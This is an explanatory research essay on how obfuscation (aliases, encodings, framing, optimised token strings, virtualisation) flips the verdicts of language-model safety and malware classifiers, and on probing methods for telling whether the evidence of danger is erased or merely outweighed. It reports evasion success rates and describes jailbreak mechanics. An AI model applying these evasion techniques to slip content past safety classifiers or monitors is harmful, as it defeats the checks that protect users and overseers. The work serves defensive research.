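# Does obfuscation erase a language-model classifier's evidence of danger, or change how the evidence is used?

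## How a language model gives a verdict and how a rewrite flips it

A language-model classifier is a large language model that labels text or code, for instance as malicious or benign. Security teams use such classifiers on scripts and source code, and chat services use them on users' messages. Some changes that look trivial to a person can fool these classifiers. In PowerShell, the scripting language that ships with Windows, the command `Invoke-WebRequest` fetches a file from the web. It can also be written as `iwr` without changing what the script does. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) replaced the long name with the short one in four malicious scripts that Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a security-tuned model, had labelled correctly. The model labelled all four altered scripts benign.

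A rewrite like this, which changes how the input looks but not what it does or means, is called an obfuscation. The seed is the original input, which the model labels correctly. The variant is the rewritten version, and the verdict is the label the model gives. The alias is not hard to read in itself, since Llama 3.1, the general-purpose Meta model from which Foundation-Sec descends, labelled the same four variants malicious.

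### From a piece of text to a label

The easiest way to build a classifier is to give a general chat model a prompt that describes the policy, includes the input and asks for a label. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. A developer who wants better results on one task can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples from that task. Guard models are the most specialised. They are often small models trained to sort messages into safe and unsafe, and they screen what goes into or comes out of a chat assistant. Meta's Llama Guard series is a common reference point.

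Underneath, these set-ups usually work the same way. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would come next. For a classifier only two of those scores matter. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, describe a small guard model for Russian and English that compares the score of "safe" with the score of "unsafe" and outputs whichever is larger. The difference between the two scores is the margin:

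margin = score(malicious) − score(benign)

A positive margin gives a malicious verdict and a negative one a benign verdict, so a rewrite succeeds when it pushes the margin through zero. If only those two labels count, the margin also fixes the probability of the malicious one:

P(malicious) = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

Suppose a seed scores 7 for malicious and 4 for benign. The margin is 3, and the probability of malicious is 95%. If the variant scores 5.2 and 5.7, the margin falls to −0.5, the probability drops to 38%, and the verdict flips. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, track the same quantity with its sign reversed, as the log-probability of "benign" minus the log-probability of "vulnerable". The margin is more informative than the verdict because it shows a rewrite's effect even when the verdict doesn't flip. A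 rewrite that lowers the margin from 3 to 0.4 has nearly worked, though the verdict is still "malicious".

Commercial interfaces often hide the scores. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) could not see the scores of GPT-6 Astra and four other models, so they had each judge write a probability for every hazard in its answer and allowed a request only if all the probabilities were below 0.35. They acknowledge that these written probabilities are a poorer guide to a model's confidence than the underlying scores. Chat models seldom output a label and instead refuse or comply. Researchers often treat a refusal as a rough substitute for the malicious verdict, though a model can recognise a request as dangerous and still answer it.

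### What happens in between

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The rest of the model processes these vectors, not the letters. `Invoke-WebRequest` and `iwr` enter the model as different tokens, so it can link them to the same command only through what it learned in training.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each layer reads the vector at every token position and adds something to it. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it through attention heads, 32 per layer in this model, and an MLP, which is a feed-forward block. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one, which is how a suspicious web address in line 2 of a script can influence the label at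 the end. The MLP works on one position at a time and transforms what has accumulated there. Neither component can delete information, but either can largely cancel it by adding its negative.

After the last layer, the model scores each label by comparing the vector at the final position with a fixed list of numbers for that label, so everything that affects the verdict has to pass through that vector.

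A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, often as a direction in the residual stream, which is a particular mixture of many numbers rather than a single one. Fetterman obtains a "malicious direction" by drawing a vector from the model's representation of benign scripts to its representation of malicious ones. A feature that tracks how dangerous the input is can be called an evidence feature.

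In a toy model whose residual stream has three numbers instead of thousands, danger lies along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Multiplying this direction by the residual stream entry by entry and adding the results gives the value of the danger feature. For a seed whose residual stream is (2, 1, 3), that value is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. The margin is computed the same way along its own direction, say (0.6, −0.5, 0.8), so it depends on both the danger feature and the second number, which counts towards benign.

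| Input | Residual stream | Danger feature | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | (2, 1, 3) | 3.6 | 3.1 | malicious |
| Variant A | (2, 9, 3) | 3.6 | −0.9 | benign |
| Variant B | (0.2, 1, 0.1) | 0.2 | −0.3 | benign |

The two variants get the same verdict for different reasons. In variant A, the danger feature is exactly as strong as in the seed but something else outweighs it, whereas in variant B the feature is almost absent.

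### What a rewrite can change

The alias changes the surface tokens. Changing letter case also gives the model different tokens, although PowerShell ignores case. The equivalents in ordinary prose are transliteration, look-alike characters, or text typed with the wrong keyboard layout.

Structural rewrites change how the code carries out its task. A script can assemble a command name from fragments while it runs, so that the name never appears in the source. A program can have its steps cut up and routed through a dispatcher (control-flow flattening), or be turned into made-up instructions that a custom interpreter executes (virtualisation). Structural changes may not always do more harm than surface ones. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, asked small models to predict what short programs would output, which tests comprehension, not the detection of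 danger. The strongest, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, got 64% right both on the original code and when meaningless names replaced the variable names. Its score fell to 57% with control-flow flattening and to 52% with misleading names, which are only a surface change.

Encodings such as Base64 or a Caesar cipher replace the whole text with a version the model must decode to find any meaning. Framing leaves the dangerous words readable and surrounds them with a role-play, a hypothetical or a stated purpose. Of all the kinds, framing fits the definition of obfuscation least well, because a new frame can change the request itself. Attackers can also use automated search to find strings of tokens, usually gibberish to a human reader, that lower the margin. In a program, they can place these strings where they don't affect what it does.

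### How far detection falls

Black-box tests, which look only at inputs and labels, give mixed results. Oblakov and colleagues ran fifteen guard models on Russian requests, both in plain form and under eight surface transforms. Twelve of the fifteen missed more harmful requests after the rewriting. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B's miss rate rose from 8% to 15%, and YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B's from 10% to 21%. The three Llama Guard models missed fewer. Llama Guard 4 missed 38% of the plain requests and 16% of the obfuscated ones, but its false alarms on harmless requests rose from 7% to 24%, so at least part of the gain came from flagging odd-looking text more freely. The team's own model also raised more false alarms on altered text, flagging under 2% of harmless requests in plain form and 26% of those in the wrong keyboard layout.

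Translating harmful requests into Chinese had surprisingly little effect in the comparison by Li, Huang and colleagues. It got 8% to 14% of the requests past judges that had flagged the English versions. The prompted models changed 5% to 9% of their verdicts when given the same input twice, so little of the effect is clearly due to translation. These models had looked far worse in a first run, with 23% to 38% of requests getting through, because the translating model had silently refused 43% of the requests. The gap disappeared once every request had a translation.

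Framing had a much larger effect in the same experiments. Adding one sentence that asked only why a person might make such a request got 56% of previously blocked requests past GPT-6 Astra and 54% past GPT-5.6 Sol. Those passes may not be errors, since explaining motives may do no harm. Llama Guard 3 failed more clearly on phishing emails, missing 62% of those it had caught before when a sentence described the email as a training example.

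*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models against ten attack strategies and found that encoded prompts did the most damage. It measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe items caught. When judging the reasoning that other models produced in response to prompts, YuFeng-XGuard-8B scored 84% overall but 39% where the prompt was encoded, and PolyGuard-8B scored 83% and 15%. Some of that drop may be an artefact, because F1 tends to fall when unsafe items are rare, and a model that cannot decode a prompt is unlikely to write much that is unsafe in reply.

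The broadest survey for source code is Li, Li and colleagues (2025), *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, which covers 19 techniques and 15 models, most of them now old. Obfuscation hardly changed the total number of vulnerabilities found, although models missed some they had found in the clean code and found others they had missed. DeepSeek-V3 found 83% of the flaws in a set of smart contracts and 88% after the comments were removed, perhaps because the comments had been misleading it. The exception was virtualisation, which made the models miss roughly 80% of the vulnerabilities they had previously detected in C and C++.

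Optimised strings flip verdicts far more often than other changes to the code. Sun and colleagues tried five ways of placing them in vulnerable C and C++ functions. For five of the six detectors they tested, at least one placement defeated 87% or more of the correct detections. The sixth, GPT-5-mini, lost 44%. In a code comment, optimised tokens flipped 92% of verdicts and random tokens flipped 13%, so length and strangeness do not account for the effect.

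Given these figures, the `iwr` result looks like a narrow weakness rather than a general failure. Fetterman tested 153 variants on Foundation-Sec, covering aliases, letter case and strings rebuilt at run time. The model still classified 134 of them as malicious, and the misses were concentrated in a few techniques.

### Why the inside matters

A detection rate measures how often a defence fails but not why, and what might fix the failure depends on the reason. If the evidence of danger is missing from the model's internal state, as in variant B of the toy example, a better method of reading that state will not recover it. The defender has to decode the input first or train the model to decode it. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives a small example using probes, which are small classifiers that read a property such as harmful intent from a model's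 internal activity. On ciphers that Llama 3.1 could not read, it reports probe scores of around 60%, where guessing would score 50%. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama on the ciphers, the probes did not need to be retrained.

If the evidence is present but outweighed, as in variant A, a probe might catch the variant without any change to the model. More training could then take a lot of compute and only replace one weakness with another. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on examples of their own attacks and then attacked it again. The success rate of attacks using code comments fell from 42% to under 1%, but the rate for attacks using renamed identifiers rose from 43% to 90%.

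When an obfuscated input gets a benign verdict, is the evidence of danger gone from the model's internal state, or is it still there but outweighed, reversed or left unused by other computation?

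## What it would mean for the evidence to be erased

In the strictest sense, which comes from information theory, the evidence is erased only if nobody could work out from the model's internal state whether the input was dangerous, even with unlimited computing power.

The relevant quantity is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose half the scripts in a collection are malicious. Someone who hasn't seen a script has one bit of uncertainty about its label, Y. If the script's text, X, settles the label, then I(X; Y) = 1 bit. The data-processing inequality limits what any computation f can do with the text:

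I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Processing a text can lose information about its label but can't add any. Obfuscation doesn't reduce the information the text carries about the label, because a rewrite that preserves a script's behaviour leaves it as malicious as before. Anyone who can work out what the new text does can still determine the label. If information about danger disappears, the model's layers must have lost it.

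### Transformers keep different inputs apart

To lose the label completely, a model would have to give dangerous and harmless texts the same internal state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that under standard conditions two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the final token position. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that a transformer's MLPs, normalisation and attention can all turn different vectors into the same one. This is compatible with the proof because a model receives only sequences of tokens, not arbitrary vectors, and there are finitely many sequences up to a given length.

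In their proof, the researchers treat the squared distance between the two final vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. The researchers therefore need to find only one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different final vectors, for example by making an attention head copy from the first position where the prompts differ. Almost every other setting then gives them different vectors too. Random initial weights have zero probability of being in the set where the distance is zero, and the researchers show that gradient descent doesn't move them into it.

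The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for chat models, with a finite vocabulary and context length. It also requires smooth activation functions, initial weights from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient-descent steps of limited size. All 18 modern models that Nikolaou and colleagues checked have suitable activation functions. But actual training can fall outside this kind of proof, for example by clipping gradients or updating weights in low precision, as von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*. A developer could also create a collision on purpose by giving two tokens the same starting vector.

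Tests on real models are consistent with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models, including Llama 3.1, and found no two with the same final vector. The closest pairs they inspected were Python snippets that differed only in blank lines at the end. von Strauss found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, mostly in deeper layers.

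Nikolaou and colleagues also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the internal states of GPT-2 Small, without error. Their method uses the vectors at every token position in a layer, and they leave recovery from only the final vector to future work. They conclude that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing".

That is strictly true, but the theorem applies equally to a randomly initialised model that has learned nothing and to a good model reading text it cannot decrypt. By this standard, every internal state contains the evidence of danger because it contains the whole prompt, so the evidence is almost never erased. The question is worth asking only if it concerns what a limited reader can extract. A reader here is anything that recovers a property from internal activity, whether a researcher's probe or the model's own later layers.

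### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an encrypted message. With unlimited computation, anyone could recover the plain text, so the two versions carry the same mutual information about any label. For a person or a machine-learning system, the plain text is far more useful. They therefore define information relative to V, a set of permitted readers:

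I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) = the minimum, over readers f in V, of the average of −log₂ f(y | x)

Here f(y | x) is the probability that reader f assigns to the correct label y given x. H_V(Y | X) is the average surprise of the best permitted reader, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity when readers receive no input. The usable information is H_V(Y | ∅) minus H_V(Y | X). It equals mutual information if V contains every possible function, but can be much smaller if V contains only linear readers.

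A two-bit example shows the gap. Let d be 1 for a dangerous input and 0 for a harmless one, and let the key k be 0 or 1, chosen by a coin flip. The model's state stores k and a masked bit c, which equals d when k is 0 and 1 − d when k is 1.

| k | c | Danger d | (c − k)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neither stored bit alone gives any information about d. A linear reader gives each state a score of w₁c + w₂k + b. The scores of the two dangerous states add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the scores of the two harmless ones, so dangerous states score no higher on average, whatever the weights. A logistic reader can do no better than answer "50%" every time. That leaves the full bit of uncertainty about d, so the usable information is 0. A reader that can square the difference between c and k recovers d exactly and gets 1 bit of usable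 information.

A linear probe's accuracy can be misleading here. A straight line can put three of the four states on the correct side, so the probe could score 75% even though the information usable by logistic regression is zero.

Suppose the next MLP computes (c − k)² and adds it to the residual stream. A linear reader can then extract one bit where it previously could extract none. The usable information has increased, but the mutual information hasn't, and the data-processing inequality says it couldn't have. An evidence feature forms the same way. The text already determines whether a script is dangerous, and the layers make that fact easy to read, though later layers can make it hard to read again.

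### Is probing trivial?

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), well before the injectivity proof, Pimentel and colleagues used the same reasoning to argue against probing. They assumed that BERT, an early language model, gives every word in every sentence a unique vector. BERT's vectors then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, so a perfect probe would measure a fact about language and reveal nothing about BERT. By the same argument, a perfect probe for danger would catch every obfuscated script but reveal nothing about the classifier.

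Their experiments show that real probes can miss information a perfect probe would extract. They compared BERT's vectors with those of fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. Since BERT's vectors also identify the word, they must contain at least as much information about its part of speech. Yet in six of the eleven languages tested, the probes extracted slightly less from BERT, by up to 4% of the total uncertainty. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data.

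Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge the usual reply, that what matters is how easily the information can be extracted. They knew of no attempt to measure this ease, with the possible exception of usable information. The reply seems convincing for a danger classifier, because the layers after any given point have fixed weights and a fixed number of steps, so they too are limited in what they can extract. Evidence in a form they can't process won't help the model classify the input correctly.

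### Erased where, and for which reader?

A claim of erasure therefore has to specify a site in the model (such as the residual stream after layer 20), a token position, and a kind of reader. The position matters because evidence can be easy to read at a suspicious command in line 2 but missing at the final token, where the model produces its label, if no attention head copied it there.

In terms of usable information, the evidence is erased at a site if I_V(state → Y) is well above zero for seeds and close to zero for variants. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) uses nearly the same test, counting a concept as removed from a representation when the usable information about it falls below a small threshold. Because I_V is an average over many inputs, the test set needs obfuscated harmless inputs as well as obfuscated dangerous ones. Otherwise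 a probe could succeed by recognising obfuscation instead of danger. *Conditional probing* (2021) adds another safeguard by measuring only the usable information beyond a baseline. If the baseline is the input's words, the measure excludes information a probe could get just by spotting a suspicious word.

Whether the evidence counts as erased can depend on the choice of reader. At the end of the network, a linear reader is a natural choice because the margin is a linear function of the final vector. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that if simple linear readers can't recover a two-valued property, the verdicts of a linear classifier with two labels can't reveal it either. The guarantee doesn't hold with more labels. In the two-bit example, a linear classifier with one label for each of the four states can identify the state, which determines d. So a judge that chooses among several hazard categories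 might still act on evidence that a linear probe misses.

Earlier in the network, linear readers may be too weak to establish erasure, since the remaining layers can carry out nonlinear computation. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a method for removing concepts from a model, states that the model can't use a concept if no reader in a family does better than a constant guess, provided the family is expressive enough compared with the model. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore includes nonlinear readers in its tests of erasure.

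The answer also depends on whether a reader keeps the direction it learned from seeds or learns a new one from variants. If the rewrite moves the evidence to another direction, a fixed reader will miss it, and the evidence will seem erased even though a retrained reader would find it.

### Presence and use

A wrong verdict doesn't show that the model has lost the evidence of danger. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a model always chooses the same label, even though the score of the other label determines the right answer exactly. A malware classifier could behave this way if every obfuscated malicious script had a margin of −0.5 and every obfuscated harmless one had a margin of −3. With a threshold of 0, the classifier would label them all benign, but a threshold of −1 would separate the malicious scripts from the harmless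 ones.

A model can also represent the correct answer internally when its output is wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a task with about 50 possible answers. When the model answered incorrectly, a linear probe on the last layer found the right answer 74% of the time.

A probe can also read information that the model doesn't use. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by removing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changed. They trained a linear classifier to read a grammatical property from BERT's vectors, removed the direction it relied on, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number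 of random directions.

Removing information about broad part-of-speech categories cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, whereas removing random directions cut it only to 90%. A probe could identify the start of a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for guessing, yet removing phrase-boundary information left accuracy at 94%. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing that information lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt word prediction.

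The result for grammatical dependencies is weaker than some of the others. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 directions to erase this information. Accuracy fell to 7%, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it to 12%, so most of the drop may have had little to do with grammar. The method also removes only the information that linear classifiers can find.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, found that probes can be a poor guide to which information a model uses. In the middle layers, replacing the activity at certain positions with activity from another image changed the model's count, although probes could read little about the count there. This result is a reason to doubt Elazar and colleagues' assumption that a model can't use information if a probe finds none. In the final layer, probes read the count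 well, but the same replacement had no effect.

*From Representation to Readout* (2026) scores how much information a trained linear probe can extract from a layer and how much the model's own output step would extract from the same layer. A much higher probe score suggests that the information is there but in a form the output step doesn't pick up. The output-step score is meant to measure what is "used", but it is still only a readout of the layer and doesn't show that the model's answer depends on the information.

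Experiments that intervene on a model's internal state still need a limited reader. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied experiments that translate this state into the variables of a proposed algorithm, swap those variables between inputs and check whether the output changes as predicted. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can appear to implement any algorithm if the nonlinear translations are unrestricted. In one test, randomly initialised language models perfectly matched an algorithm for a simple grammar task that they couldn't do.

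Some philosophers would not call an unused feature a representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criterion that a system must use the information to perform its task, and objects that tying representation to particular tasks makes the idea less general. For obfuscation, it is more practical to treat the presence of evidence and its use as separate questions, because a probe could catch a variant if the evidence is present, even when the classifier misses it by not using that evidence.

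### What each outcome predicts

The margin can be split, roughly, into the contribution of the danger feature and everything else:

margin = w × d + r

The strength of the danger feature is now d, the effect of each unit of it on the margin is w, and the rest of the margin is r. In the earlier toy model, the seed had d = 3.6, w = 1 and r = −0.5, which gives a margin of 3.1. A change in any of the three numbers can flip the verdict.

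The evidence is erased if d falls close to zero. The model may never have computed it, as when the model can't decode a cipher. Or the model may have computed it and then overwritten it, for example when a later layer adds the feature's negative to the residual stream.

If d stays high, the evidence is rerouted, and other computation can prevent it from leading to a "dangerous" classification in several ways. The model ignores the feature when w drops to zero, perhaps because an attention head that normally carries the evidence forward attends to something else. The feature is outweighed when w stays the same but r becomes strongly negative. It is reversed when w becomes negative, so that stronger evidence of danger pushes the model towards "benign". This might happen if a script looks like a security exercise and its most alarming parts make that reading more plausible.

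The table gives one numerical example of each. The last column shows the margin after a researcher removes the danger feature from the variant by setting d to zero.

| Outcome | d | w | r | Margin | Where a suitable reader finds the evidence | Margin after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never formed | 0.2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.3 | In no layer | −0.5 |
| Overwritten | 0.2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.3 | In earlier layers only | −0.5 |
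| Ignored | 3.6 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Into late layers | −0.5 |
| Outweighed | 3.6 | 1 | −4.5 | −0.9 | Into late layers | −4.5 |
| Reversed | 3.6 | −1 | −0.5 | −4.1 | Into late layers | −0.5 |

Reading the internal state can show whether the evidence was erased or rerouted, but not how it was rerouted. Removing the feature can show how, because the margin stays the same if the model wasn't using the feature, falls if the feature was outweighed and rises if it was reversed. However, removal has almost no effect both when the evidence never formed and when the model doesn't use it, so researchers need both kinds of test. They can also do the opposite and put the seed's activity back into the variant.

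A reading from one middle layer isn't enough to show that evidence never formed. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy, because those layers had largely rebuilt the information. When they removed it from a layer in the second half of the network, the loss was 17 to 46 points.

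The site matters for rerouting as well. Because the label scores use fixed weights, w cannot differ between seed and variant after the last layer. If the model ignores or reverses the evidence, it must do so earlier. When an attention head fails to copy the evidence to the final token, it is correct to say both that the evidence was ignored at the earlier position and that it never formed at the final one.

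Real cases may also combine both changes. For example, if a rewrite halves d to 1.8 and lowers r to −2, the margin is −0.2. Restoring d alone would raise the margin to 1.6, and restoring r alone would raise it to 1.3. Either would bring back the malicious verdict, so naming only one of the changes as the cause would be misleading.

### When there was no danger feature to begin with

All of these outcomes assume that the model recognised danger in the seed. It might instead have learned to recognise signs of safety and to call everything else malicious. Suppose its margin starts at 3 and drops by 1.5 for each familiar sign of harmless code, such as a standard copyright notice. A malicious seed with none of these signs scores 3. Adding three of them lowers the margin to −1.5 and flips the verdict, although the model has neither erased nor rerouted any evidence of danger.

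This case is easy to mistake for erasure. A probe could separate malicious seeds from harmless ones because the malicious ones lack signs of safety, and a researcher might mistake the direction it learned for a danger feature. When the rewrite added those signs, the probe's score would fall as if the evidence of danger had disappeared. A model like this should also flag harmless text that looks unfamiliar. Some of the guard models that Oblakov and colleagues tested did so, although a model with a real danger feature could make the same mistake.

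A better check is to delete only the harmful command from the seed. If the model relied on that command, the margin should fall sharply. If it relied on the absence of safe signs, it will still classify the script as malicious.

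## Evidence from reading internal states

The simplest test for erasure is to build a probe that detects danger from the model's internal states, using inputs the model labels correctly, and then apply it to obfuscated variants that changed the model's label. If the probe still separates dangerous variants from harmless ones, the evidence survived at that point in the model. If it doesn't, the evidence may be gone, or the probe may never have measured danger.

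### Three kinds of reader

Every reader starts from the residual stream at one layer and one token position, a vector h. To build a linear probe, a researcher runs the model on a few hundred labelled inputs, records h for each one, and fits a vector of weights w and a constant b so that

P(dangerous) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

comes out near 1 for dangerous inputs and near 0 for harmless ones. The product w · h works as in the toy model. The same formula turns a margin into a probability, so the probe in effect gives its own verdict from inside the model. The researcher leaves the model's weights alone and checks the probe on inputs that played no part in the fitting.

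A difference-of-means direction needs no fitting. The researcher averages h over harmful inputs and over harmless ones, and subtracts:

v = mean h (harmful) − mean h (harmless)

In the earlier toy model, if harmful inputs averaged (2, 1, 3) and harmless ones (0.5, 1, 1), v would be the difference, (1.5, 0, 2), which is 2.5 times the danger direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). A new input gets a high reading if its h points the same way as v. Researchers often measure this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. The method can't separate danger from other differences between the two sets. If the harmful examples are also longer on average, v will partly reflect length.

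In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built such directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception, using 1,000 short stories for each side. On a typical direction built from only 8 stories per side, a new story that expressed the concept scored higher than one that expressed its opposite 81% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. Yet two directions built from different sets of 8 stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, so a direction can separate two concepts accurately before there are enough stories to make it stable.

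A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. It is a small network that learns to describe h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder (W_enc and b_enc) scores every direction in the dictionary, which can contain more than 100,000, and the function φ sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder (W_dec and b_dec) adds up the remaining directions, weighted by their scores. Training brings this sum, ĥ, as close to h as possible. Researchers work out what a direction stands for from the texts that activate it. If a direction for malicious downloads was active for the seed and inactive for the variant, that would suggest the rewrite had erased the evidence.

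That conclusion could easily be wrong. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) searched for single-token changes that would disturb these descriptions in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. In their main experiment, the changes reduced overlap with the original set of active entries to 20–30%. But they had little effect on linear probes that read the residual stream directly. Across the three models, the share of harmful prompts these probes missed rose by 0 to 2.3 percentage points.

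Even swapping in an ordinary synonym changed about 30% of the active dictionary entries, although it never switched off the individual entries the researchers were following. Li and colleagues don't reject sparse autoencoders because of this, and they hope better methods will filter out the noise. For now, an inactive entry is poor evidence that information was erased unless a direct reading of the residual stream also shows the loss.

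### High scores from shallow patterns

Linear probes can also fail on datasets they weren't trained on. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were right about 99% of the time on new prompts from the same datasets, but mostly failed on other datasets. One probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.5% on the kind of data it was trained on, but caught only 42% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and 29% of those in HarmBench, both standard collections.

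To test what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its grammar, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. A Llama probe trained on AdvBench still flagged 79% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts. It flagged only 4% after GPT-4o also reworded them, so it had been relying largely on the phrasing of the instructions. The probes also reacted to alarming words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. On the original datasets, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes, usually scoring above 95%.

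The models themselves did much better than the probes. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models identified between 96.5% and 99.8% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench and almost never flagged a harmless one. A probe can therefore fail on inputs that the model can recognise as dangerous, so its failure doesn't prove that the evidence of danger was erased.

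However, asking a model whether a request is dangerous changes the input, and the model may work out the answer only because it was asked. A chat model that receives the request without the question might not compute the same feature. A classifier's prompt always includes the question, so a probe may find more evidence of danger in a classifier than in a chat model.

### What a fair test needs

The researcher should train the tool that reads the classifier's internal states only on plain inputs, so that it can't learn to recognize obfuscation. They should then test it on obfuscated variants that changed the classifier's verdict, because variants the classifier still catches reveal little about its mistakes. The test should also include harmless text obfuscated in the same way. The table shows the expected readings in four situations.

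| Situation | Plain harmful | Plain harmless | Obfuscated harmful | Obfuscated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader tracks danger and the evidence survives | high | low | high | low |
| The reader tracks danger and the evidence is erased | high | low | low | low |
| The reader tracks the usual wording of harmful text | high | low | low | low |
| The reader also reacts to odd-looking text | high | low | high | high |

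Even this test can't show whether obfuscation erased the evidence or the reader detects only the usual wording of harmful text. A researcher can distinguish these possibilities by training a second reader on obfuscated inputs.

A flexible probe trained to read a model's internal states may memorise its training data. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could do well only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

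On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and got 71.2% of the random labels right, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer did about as well on the real task, at 97.3%, but got 92.8% of the random labels right, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. For a danger classifier, the random labels could be assigned to whole inputs, as in the version that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes.

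*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the use of selectivity to compare probes. It reports a probe that scored 74% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those tested, although other experiments had ranked it the most selective. The paper also questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang themselves found that random labels were easier to learn from ELMo's first layer than from its second, perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

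A control task also wouldn't have exposed the fault that Wang and colleagues found. Phrases typical of harmful prompts correlate with the real labels but not with random ones, so a probe that relies on them can be highly selective. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more suitable control. Its probes predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning into another run will work. Early states work more often than late ones, so the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 of the real probes they report for their main layers beat these controls, which shows that the real probes used more than position. For obfuscated text, the equivalent control would shuffle the danger labels within each type of rewrite.

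### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

Most of the evidence on flipped verdicts comes from jailbreaks, which are rewrites that get a chat model to answer a request it would normally refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined jailbreaks in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Chat software wraps each message in a template, so a few fixed tokens follow the user's last word. When the researchers left those tokens out, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 59%. This suggests that the decision to refuse forms largely at the template tokens, after the model has processed the request.

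They therefore took readings at the last token of the message and the last token of the template. At each layer, they took the state's cosine similarity to the average state for harmful requests and subtracted its similarity to the average state for harmless ones, then averaged the differences over layers. At the end of the message, harmful requests that the model answered mostly still read as harmful, and harmless requests that it refused read as harmless. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed, and the readings matched whether the model answered or refused.

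The difference of means at the end of the message gives a harmfulness direction, and the difference at the end of the template gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

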